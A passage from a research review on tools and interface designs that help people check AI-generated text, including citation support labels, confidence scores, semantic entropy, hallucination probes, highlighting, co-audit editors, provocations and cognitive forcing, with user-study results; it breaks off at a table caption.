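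Some evidence suggests that people check sources more often when it is easy to do so. In Warren and colleagues' study, when there was no explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, which was in the same window as the claim. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants opened a web link for only about a quarter of the answers that had one. The layout may account for only part of this gap, because the tasks differed in other ways and Warren and colleagues explicitly gave participants the option of doing more research.

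*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) describes several designs that shorten the search within a source. One of them, Traceable Text, links phrases in an AI-written summary to the corresponding phrases in the original, so a reader who doubts a date can go straight to the sentence that gives it. Links at this level could also expose additions, such as the public education campaign in the wrong answer about the capercaillie. A single citation to the whole article would seem to cover the campaign too, but a link for that phrase would have no matching passage to point to.

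Another design, attribution gradients, splits each generated statement into separate claims and links them to evidence. It sorts the evidence by whether it supports or contradicts the claim and whether it is first-degree or one step removed. Splitting a statement helps when a source supports only part of it. The Neptune example would become one claim about spacecraft and another about moons. Showing contradictory evidence also helps, because a search for support tends to find pages that agree.

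Related designs helped readers in the earlier experiments on a chatbot's claims about data and on court filings. The reviewers of court filings had the cited documents at hand and a fixed list of requirements to check, which makes a citation more useful than it is to someone casually reading a chatbot's answer.

Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling how a source supports a statement. They gave four commercial systems a short report about a fictional company whose "total revenue" had reached $847.2 million, and asked for the company's revenue. One system repeated the figure, another quoted it with some of the surrounding words, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote a new sentence about "revenue", which assumes that revenue and total revenue are the same. An ordinary audit would count all four answers as supported.

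The differences matter more if someone asks whether Acme is doing well. The report might mention growth and "strong performance", but the model's answer also depends on how it defines doing well and which facts it uses. Under the proposal, labels would show whether a statement is a quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction, a generalisation from examples or a conclusion that depends on an extra assumption. A reader with little time could skip the quotations and examine the assumptions.

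The proposal still needs a workable set of labels. Sarkar and colleagues point out that almost any inference depends on some unstated premise, so the last category could include nearly everything. They suggest testing whether trained people apply the labels consistently and whether ordinary readers find them useful. Many statements also draw on several passages, some of which may conflict, and a single label would not show this.

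The labels would be AI judgments, and some are much easier to verify than others. A program can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, as Google DeepMind's assistant did with its evidence, but no test that simple can confirm that a conclusion follows from a passage. A mistaken "deduction" label could therefore persuade readers to trust the statements that most need checking.

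## Confidence labels and highlighted text

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and a reader who has time to check only three has to choose which. A system can help by showing its confidence in each part, with a percentage beside the answer, a colour behind doubtful words or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". These signals give no evidence for or against a claim, so they help only if confidence tends to be lower where the text is wrong and readers respond by doubting or checking those parts.

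### Where a confidence signal comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty estimates based on word probabilities, on the model's own stated confidence and on agreement among repeated answers.

A model gives each token a probability as it generates text. To calculate a word's uncertainty, Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, convert the average back into a probability and subtract it from 1. For example, if the word "uncertainty" consists of the tokens "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average logarithm is −0.34. This corresponds to a probability of 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 29%. An interface can then shade the word, using darker red for higher uncertainty.

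Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, point out that this probability may not be what users mean by uncertainty. It measures how likely the model was to choose those words, so it can be low simply because "big" and "large" would both do. The model may also give a popular misconception a high probability.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage takes less work, and the result is easy to read. But the percentage is generated text too, so it can be wrong like the rest of the answer. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that models' expressions of confidence and doubt are poorly calibrated and often overconfident.

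The last method is to ask the same question several times and count the answers that agree. Google DeepMind's researchers did this to decide which sentences to leave to people. Counting is easy when the only possible ratings are "accurate" and "inaccurate", but harder when the answers are in prose, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and others introduced in 2023, measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes the procedure, a language program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

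*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened. Seven answers mean 1932, two mean 1934 and one means 1928. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean 1932, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten different dates would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. If the program compared exact wording instead of meaning, ten answers that agreed on 1932 but phrased it differently would also score 2.30.

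A low score shows that the model is consistent, not that it is right. If its training text often repeated the mistaken claim that Edison invented the light bulb, the model may give that answer all ten times. The entropy is then 0, as it would be for a fact the model reliably gets right, and asking a hundred times would make no difference. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) includes a "blindness test" of this kind of detector. For each claim, the detector checks whether each of 25 answers from the same model supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If all 25 repeat a falsehood, the score is again 0, because the detector uses only the model's own answers.

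Semantic entropy is better suited to some hallucinations than to others. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents it as a way to detect confabulations, which are statements the model makes up. For example, a model that makes up a person's birthday is likely to give a different date when asked again.

The method also takes a lot of computation because, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it always needs several answers to the same question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes reducing the computation by using a small classifier to estimate the entropy from the model's internal state. But even a perfect estimate would be low for a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

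### What calibration does and doesn't provide

Suppose a chatbot labels 100 claims "85% confident". The label is well calibrated if about 85 of the claims are true. If only 60 are true, the chatbot is overconfident by 25 percentage points. A reader cannot detect overconfidence from a single false claim, because about 15 of the 100 claims would be false even if the label were well calibrated.

A confidence label helps readers choose what to check only if it tends to be higher on true claims than on false ones. Calibration alone does not ensure this, because a chatbot that is right 85% of the time could put "85% confident" on every claim and be perfectly calibrated. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence separated true claims from false ones better than readers could, so a label based on it might help them.

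### How people understand "85% confident"

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) used interviews, a survey and an experiment to study what ordinary users make of such labels. Warren also led the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence*, but this one is about everyday questions to chatbots. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

In March 2025, the researchers interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. The participants saw designs for a chatbot that answered questions about a medicine's side effects and labeled its confidence with terms such as "high confidence" or "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage because it seemed more exact.

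Participants disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage could therefore mislead some readers. About one in seven answers marked "85% confident" would be wrong, but someone who reads the label as "already checked" has no reason to look for errors.

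The May 2025 survey covered 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least once a month. Some 94.7% said they checked its answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. They most often looked for more information online, read the chatbot's sources or looked at what other internet users had written. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were among the least common methods. More people said they checked because they needed accuracy (58.5%) than because the subject was important (38.9%).

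About 81% of respondents had received at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous month, as far as they knew. Most thought it important to be told when a chatbot was unsure, especially about health (79%) and legal matters (77%), but also about everyday questions (59%). These answers are self-reported, and the experiments on citations suggest that many people who have the chance to check do so less than they believe.

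### An experiment with 5,151 people

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 AI users in the US one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Half of the versions were wrong. The correct gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant sparingly, while the wrong one recommended daily watering. The mathematics answer gave the acceleration of a 2-kilogram block pushed with a force of 4 newtons, either correctly as 2 metres per second squared or wrongly as 8. The medical answers gave different doses of a blood-pressure drug.

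Some people saw the answer with no indicator. The others saw one of five designs: a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers, so the indicator was unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

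On a five-point scale, people gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and incorrect answers 3.63. By a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings, a randomly chosen correct answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 55% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance.

High confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, a small effect, but as large as the effect of the answer being correct. The researchers found no sign that confidence affected ratings of right and wrong answers differently, so these readers could not tell when it was misleading. The two effects can therefore be added, and a wrong answer with high confidence would score about 3.7, as would a right answer with low confidence.

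The choice of design mattered little. Average accuracy ratings ranged from 3.66 for the bubble to 3.79 for source icons among the designs with reported figures. No two designs differed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Percentages, which most of the interviewees had preferred, produced the lowest initial trust. The differences in trust between designs disappeared after people learned whether the answer was right. Their trust fell by an average of 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right.

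The participants judged a screenshot, so they could not open the sources or click "Learn more" to find out what the confidence was based on. They had nothing to decide, and because they saw only one answer, they could not learn from experience how reliable the labels were. A label that prompts people to check might be useful in practice without changing a rating like this, and the experiment could not detect that benefit.

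### Putting the doubt into words

A chatbot can also express uncertainty in the text of its answer. Kim and colleagues gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, while the others saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine. Some answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…", some with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but…", and some had no hedge.

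People who saw the first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges. An unplanned analysis suggested that they improved because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge could be due to chance, so these results do not establish that the first-person form works better.

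The researchers varied the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The hedges may have helped by making people more likely to consult other sources. If people had only become less willing to believe answers in general, they would have rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones, which would have offset some of the gain.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

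| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty certain" persuaded many more readers than "pretty sure", though a writer might use the two interchangeably. A correct answer that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" would be almost useless to these readers. An overconfident model could easily use the same list of phrases to make its errors more convincing.

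### Colouring the doubtful passages

A hedge at the start of an answer applies to all of it, even though most of it may be right. Highlighting can confine the doubt to particular phrases. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films beside a paragraph from Wikipedia. The researchers had written the answer so that about half of it was wrong. For example, it called the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary.

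Participants compared several ways of marking the errors, using colours from red for false to green for true. They preferred the version that coloured every phrase over versions that coloured only the doubtful parts or added numbers. They also rated the answer easier to validate with the colours than without them. On average, their trust in the system rose, even though the colours showed that half of its answer was wrong. People who had at first thought the answer accurate lowered their trust. Some participants may have been rating the system's openness about its errors more than the answer.

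*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 208 people in total. The first matches the 2024 study in participants and materials, and the second used new scenarios. People again preferred colour on every phrase. But the researchers assigned the scores by hand, so the colours were far more reliable than a real detector's would be. The researchers also asked for ratings but didn't count how many errors people found.

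*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared highlighting doubtful content with hiding it or making it vaguer. The 148 participants trusted the altered answers more and thought their quality no worse. But a detector that hides doubtful content without involving readers also removes some true statements, and the false ones it misses stay in a text that readers now trust more.

Other studies found that highlighting lowered trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults, using answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw low-certainty text highlighted in orange, sometimes with high-certainty text in green. Compared with people who saw no highlighting, this group trusted the answers less, was less willing to share them and spent less time evaluating them, whereas a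 designer would want a warning to make people spend more time evaluating.

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether confidence is high or low. Their design does not quite show this, because nobody saw green highlighting alone. Trust fell less when green appeared with orange than when orange appeared alone, so green may have raised trust slightly. The study also did not measure whether people became better at telling true statements from false ones.

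In a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, which Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. Highlights that show support for an answer can have the opposite effect. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had a model highlight the facts from a question that it used in its answer. The highlights helped people recognise correct answers quickly, but also tended to persuade them that wrong answers were right.

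### Word-by-word marks and what readers do with them

Villavicencio and colleagues tested marks on single words with 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person judged eight answers to difficult medical questions, four right and four wrong, and could follow links or search the web. There were four groups of 48. The first saw no confidence signal, the second a single score for the whole answer, the third a score for each reasoning step, and the fourth every word shaded according to its probability. The figures below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, so they do not add up exactly.

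| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence signal | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% without a signal. They accepted about six percentage points more of the right answers and six more of the wrong ones. Half of the answers were wrong, so the changes cancelled out. None of the signals significantly improved accuracy. People may have agreed more because shading a few words made the rest look checked. The researchers also note that models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so those errors would get little shading.

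People who saw a score for each step opened links and searched the web less often than people with no signal. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking, although the scores came from the same model as the answer.

Word probabilities may be a poor guide to what needs attention. Warren and colleagues cite *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, a study by Vasconcelos and others that highlighted the parts of AI-written code that programmers were likely to edit. These highlights helped programmers finish faster, and the programmers preferred them.

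### Detecting invented names as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a small classifier, or probe, to detect invented names, dates and citations from the generator's internal state at each token. To create the training labels, they had Claude search the web and mark such details in thousands of long answers as supported or not. Because the probe runs while the model is writing, an interface could highlight a doubtful name as soon as it appears, without collecting ten more answers.

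On long answers by the model Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. It caught about 70% of the invented details and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 details were invented, it would correctly flag about 70 and wrongly flag about 90. The labels, which came from Claude, were also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

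The probe looks for details that do not exist or do not fit, so it may miss a false connection between real ones, as Obeso and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it might not flag a claim that Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, because both the writer and the book are real. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more complex probe for the same kind of detail and reports better detection.

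Obeso and colleagues evaluated their probe on labelled text, not on readers. Its marks should be more useful than raw word probabilities because they separate true from false details better, but the results with shaded words show that this needs testing. Whether the marks help also depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose a mark makes readers more likely to reject a detail by the same amount, whether the detail is true or false. If *p* is the share of details that are true, the marks raise average accuracy only if

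(1 − *p*) × (share of false details marked) > *p* × (share of true details marked).

With the probe's rates of 70% and 10%, this holds when *p* is below 87.5%. If accepting a false detail does five times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the limit rises to about 97%. A warning that is equally likely to mark true and false details, such as a random hedge, raises accuracy only if the generator is wrong more than half the time. The calculation changes if readers check the marked details instead of rejecting them, because a false alarm then only wastes time.

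*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for readers who check generated text. The system uses signals that the generator produces while writing to estimate how doubtful each passage is. It lists the most doubtful passages first and explains what might be wrong with each and how to check it. In the experiment, 18 people prepared an AI-written text for a teammate and could check only five passages. Each did this once with U-Lens and once with labels that rated the support for every sentence as low, medium or high.

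With the labels, participants spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Both versions used the same model to score sentences, so much of the improvement probably came from the ranking, the smaller passages and the explanations. However, the researchers had excluded texts that were nearly free of errors, where even a good ranking would lead to many wasted checks.

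Participants did not always recognise the errors in the passages they checked. They judged 72.5% of the checked passages correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that was not statistically significant in such a small group. About 97% of the passages they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so calling every one wrong would have scored about 97%. Participants could put off a judgment, which may explain some of the shortfall. The rest would be errors they accepted after U-Lens had pointed to the passage and they had chosen a way to check it.

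## Checking tools and critical questions in office software

After a tool such as U-Lens flags a doubtful passage, someone still has to check it. Other tools help with that check inside the spreadsheet, document editor or web browser where people work. Some translate the AI's output into a form the user can inspect. Others prompt the user to question the output, or delay the AI's advice until the user has had time to think.

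### Double-checking a spreadsheet

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Microsoft Research, introduced the name "co-audit" for tools that help people double-check AI-generated content. It describes using an AI assistant as a cycle in which a person makes a request, the system responds, and the person compares the response with what they wanted. The person may accept the response, find a mistake, or realise that they asked for the wrong thing. Co-audit is broader than fact-checking because a formula can be correct and still answer a question the user didn't mean to ask.

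Their main example is for people who use spreadsheets but may not be able to read computer code:

1. The user types "calculate average monthly sales".
2. A language model writes a line of Python code that creates a new column and fills it with the "sales" column divided by 12.
3. The system translates the code back into two plain steps: create the column "monthly_sales_avg", and divide the column "sales" by 12.
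4. The user compares these steps with what they meant, edits them if necessary, and sees how the code changes.

The plain steps show that the code divides by 12, which assumes that the column holds yearly totals. If each row already holds one month's sales, the results will be far too small. Someone who knows the data can spot this in the steps without knowing Python, but might miss it in a column of plausible numbers. The check works because the translation starts from the code, whereas a description based on the original request would read "average monthly sales" whatever the code did.

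A related tool, ColDeco, splits a calculation into intermediate columns and groups the rows that the program handles the same way. In one example, a generated program is supposed to form people's initials from their first, middle and last names, but it wrongly returns a missing value for some rows. ColDeco separates those rows from the ones with initials, so the user can inspect a few rows from each group instead of the whole table. The grouping would not make a mistake stand out if it affected every row in the same way.

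Gordon and colleagues also propose ten principles for designing such tools:

- Don't rely on the language model alone to check itself.
- Cite reliable sources.
- Teach users how to write effective requests.
- Use visuals as well as text.
- Have the user choose between several options.
- Direct the user's attention to the likeliest errors.
- Show how parts of the output relate to the request or source document.
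- Involve more than one person.
- Reuse tools made for checking human work, such as formula debuggers.
- Make sure that the tool is worth the time users spend on it each week.

The principles came out of a one-day workshop and later discussions, not experiments. Gordon and colleagues illustrate the first with the case of a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real. It wrongly said they were, and a judge later fined the lawyer. To support directing attention to likely errors, they cite an experiment in which coloured confidence marks on measurements helped people spot wrong information faster. The later studies of highlighting and citations give more mixed results, so following a principle does not guarantee that people will find more errors. Gordon and colleagues also warn that users may rely too much on a co-audit tool if they misunderstand what it covers, or too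 little if it gives them too much to check.

### Warnings about added facts

A tool can reduce the amount of checking by warning people only about information that the AI has added. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, a text editor that does this. GPT-4 suggests changes, which the writer can accept or dismiss, and the model labels each suggestion according to whether it adds information to the document. Correcting "Lets" to "Let's" adds none, but recommending a restaurant does. This approach works because a model can usually detect that a statement is new to the document, even though it may fail to detect that the statement is false. The researchers labelled 200 suggestions by hand, and their labels matched the model's on 97.5% of them.

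If an AI suggestion adds information, InkSync shows a warning and a button for verifying the information. The button brings up search queries that open in a browser, and the writer, rather than InkSync, decides whether the information is correct. Later, the writer or a colleague can open an audit view and run the same kind of check. This view highlights all the AI's text in the document, with new information in yellow and other changes in grey.

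In a first experiment without these safeguards, participants edited emails for a fictional travel agency. Of 200 emails, 28% contained minor factual errors and 12% major ones. The errors, which nobody had planted, included a recommendation to visit a zoo that had closed permanently in 2017. Laban and colleagues consider the figures a lower bound because they relied partly on software to find the errors.

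In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the model to include subtle errors in every other reply. Thirty-five people wrote emails about trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, with and without the warnings and search queries. People kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate suggestions without these aids and 43.5% with them. The paper's introduction describes this as a 44% reduction in the inaccurate edits that people accepted, but the number per email fell from 2.3 to 1.7, or about 26%. The comparison counts only inaccurate suggestions, so it does not show whether people also rejected accurate suggestions more often.

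Writers with the warnings still accepted more than half of the inaccurate suggestions. They started about two checks per email, although the model made about six suggestions, half of them wrong. A check took 44 seconds on average, so checking all six would have taken about four and a half of the five minutes they had for the task. Time pressure probably explains some of the errors they let through.

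The audit gave people another five minutes just for checking. When an email went through both stages, writers and auditors together prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits. If writers had kept out 43.5%, the auditors must have caught roughly half of the rest. This is only an estimate, because the audit covered only emails with at least five AI edits.

People's opinions of the system were more favourable than these results. They rated the ease of verification 4.3 out of 5 and the usefulness of the warnings 4.0. In an earlier survey of 64 office workers, about 60% said they used an outside tool, such as a search engine, to verify information from a language model before adding it to a document. The survey did not record how often they did so or what they missed.

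### Three ways of checking an article about data

InkSync's users had one way to verify a suggestion. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave people several ways and watched how they combined them. FYI, presented in August 2026, is a browser extension for articles based on data that the reader can download. It opens a panel beside the article with four tools. Auto Check analyses the data and gives a verdict with reasons and a chart. AI Chat answers questions and can search the web. Table Explorer and Chart Builder use no AI, so readers sort, filter and plot the data themselves.

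Twenty-two people, most of them experienced with charts and AI, spent up to about half an hour checking an article on the film industry against data on 1,724 films. The researchers identified three patterns of work:

- AI first: nine people started with an AI tool and confirmed its answer with a chart or table.
- Manual first: six people examined the data themselves and used AI as a supplement, if at all.
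- Side by side: four people ran AI and manual checks together and compared the results.

One participant fitted two of these patterns, four fitted none, and people often changed their approach from one claim to the next. For example, one participant relied on AI at first but used mainly charts after Auto Check gave a wrong verdict. Because the groups were so small and people moved between them, the study cannot show which pattern finds the most errors.

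Three of the article's six planted claims were true, two were misleading, and one could not be settled from the data. The table covers the 79 cases with both an Auto Check verdict and a participant's verdict on a planted claim.

| Planted claim | Auto Check correct | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
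| All | 71% | 76% |

Most of the mistakes on misleading claims came from one statement, which combined the correct fact that dramas had the highest average rating on the film site IMDb with the conclusion that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. A chart of average ratings confirms the fact but doesn't support the conclusion. Ten participants tended to stop checking once a chart they had made seemed to settle a claim, and confidence in "verified" verdicts averaged 6.6 out of 7.

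Agreement between tools also made people more confident. But Auto Check and AI Chat both used GPT-4.1, so they could easily make the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with the original data. Participants who found charts difficult had to depend more on AI tools that they trusted less. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues had no comparison group without AI, so their results do not show whether Auto Check made people more or less accurate.

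### Short critiques beside the AI's suggestions

A tool can also raise doubts without checking any facts. "Provocations", short texts shown beside an AI suggestion, point out its limitations, risks or alternatives. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) presents them as a more specific successor to the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. Provocations can question a choice that has no single correct answer, whereas trained critic models look for flaws in a finished response.

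Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested provocations with 24 spreadsheet users. The AI suggested criteria for shortlisting either charities applying for grants or films for a family evening. Half of the participants also saw a provocation with each criterion. In the paper's example, the AI suggests favouring specific proposals, and the provocation warns that a more detailed proposal may not succeed.

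People who saw provocations produced more varied shortlists and made more comments about the criteria while thinking aloud, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On a scale where 1 means two lists are identical, the median similarity was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them for charities, and 0.55 and 0.77 for films. Participants' comments gave more direct evidence that provocations can prompt thought. One participant, for example, had not considered that a new charity might lack a record of past performance. But there was no correct shortlist, so the experiment could not measure whether people found more errors.

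On one questionnaire item, however, people with provocations were less likely to say they had considered that the AI's suggestion could be wrong. They averaged 3.08 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for people without provocations (*p* = 0.039). This was one of 14 questions, and if the answers were independent, there would be about a 43% chance of at least one *p* value this low by luck. But people with provocations also agreed more strongly that the system "provides security" (*p* = 0.003), so they may have felt that the tool was already checking the suggestions for them.

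Provocations may also lose their effect with use. Some participants compared them with cookie notices and licence agreements, which people routinely ignore, and said they would pay less attention when in a hurry. One participant who knew the subject well found that the provocations only repeated familiar points.

### What office workers report about their own thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of how they used it in their jobs. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of these, or about 59%. Critical thinking could also mean improving a request or adjusting the tone of an email, so this figure doesn't measure how often people checked facts. In their written answers, 114 people mentioned comparing the output with outside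 sources, and 23 mentioned checking sources that the AI had cited.

People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident that the AI could do the task. The odds roughly halved with each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale (a change of −0.69 in log-odds). The odds rose by about 30% with each point of people's confidence in their own ability to do the task, and by about 36% with each point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output.

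These are correlations between people's own reports. They could reflect over-reliance, but people may also sensibly check less on tasks where AI has proved reliable. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the outputs were correct or whether anyone's checking found an error. They also noticed that some participants confused spending less effort on a task with thinking less critically about it.

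The reasons people gave for not thinking critically suggest where different tools might help. Forty-four mentioned a lack of time, including a salesperson who had to meet a daily quota. Fifty-eight had trouble inspecting the output, for instance because they did not know the subject, and 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI. A provocation might make someone in the last group stop and think, but it would do less for people who lack time or knowledge. They might benefit more from a ready-made search query or a plain-language version of a formula.

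### Making people think before they see the advice

Doctors have used checklists and planned pauses to interrupt hasty judgments. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace in 75% of cases.

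Three versions of the system used cognitive forcing. One asked people for their own decision before showing the AI's advice and letting them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, two ordinary versions showed the advice and an explanation immediately. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient to replace.

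| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. The average hides the improvement because the extra thinking seems to have had a cost when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so accuracy on the others must have been about

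(57% − 0.25 × 27%) / 0.75 ≈ 67%

with cognitive forcing. The same calculation gives 72% with immediate advice. These are rough figures, because the percentages in the table come from separate statistical models.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but not as more mentally demanding. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, although these differences were not significant. Across all the designs with AI, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose a design by user ratings could therefore end up with more over-reliance.

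The researchers also report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped others, but this depends on which part of the task is counted. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. For choosing the right ingredient alone, the gains were closer, at 21 and 17 percentage points.

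### Tests with generated text in 2026

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested cognitive forcing in AI-assisted writing, which is closer to this report's topic than meals are. The system showed users a plan of how it would carry out a request. A version called "Assumptions" reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. But users considered a "What if" version more helpful, so their opinions again did not match what worked best. Checking a plan is a different task from spotting a false date or an invented quotation in the finished text.

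*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) measured over-reliance by the errors that remained in people's finished work. As *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the study, 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a model that inserted plausible falsehoods. People who over-relied tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip reading the task carefully, keep going back to the model, and accept false information even after hesitating over it. A provocation that only makes people hesitate may therefore not prevent errors.

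General warnings about AI have a similar weakness. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes an experiment that taught participants to be wary of AI as a source. They came to trust AI less, but its false statements influenced their reasoning as much as before. InkSync's warnings did reduce the number of errors people accepted, perhaps because each warning was about a particular statement and came with a way to check it.

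## Chatbot fact-checks of news and readers' later skill

A tool that helps people judge one claim may also change how well they later judge others without it. The research on this question comes from studies of news, in which participants judged headlines, captions and rumours, many of them written by people. These studies show how readers respond when a chatbot gives them a right, wrong or uncertain verdict. The responses probably carry over to generated text, since the reader again has a claim and an AI's opinion of it.

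The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over from news to generated text. A political headline comes with clues such as its publisher and the party it favours, and it is often false as a whole. A hallucination may be one wrong figure in a correct paragraph, but the reader can sometimes compare it with a source document. The skills also differ, so learning to spot a fake photograph does not make someone better at noticing that a summary overstates a paper's findings.

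### Verdicts on political headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. In March 2023 they asked it whether each of 40 real headlines about US politics was likely to be true. Half of the headlines were true. Some participants then saw the headlines alone, some saw them with ChatGPT's answers, and some could click to reveal the answers. One set of participants said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

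ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. To see whether its answers helped readers, the researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw ChatGPT's answers than among people who saw only the headlines, a difference that could be due to chance. People who could choose whether to see the answers had almost the same discernment as those who saw only the headlines.

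The table shows how ChatGPT answered and how seeing its answers changed people's belief.

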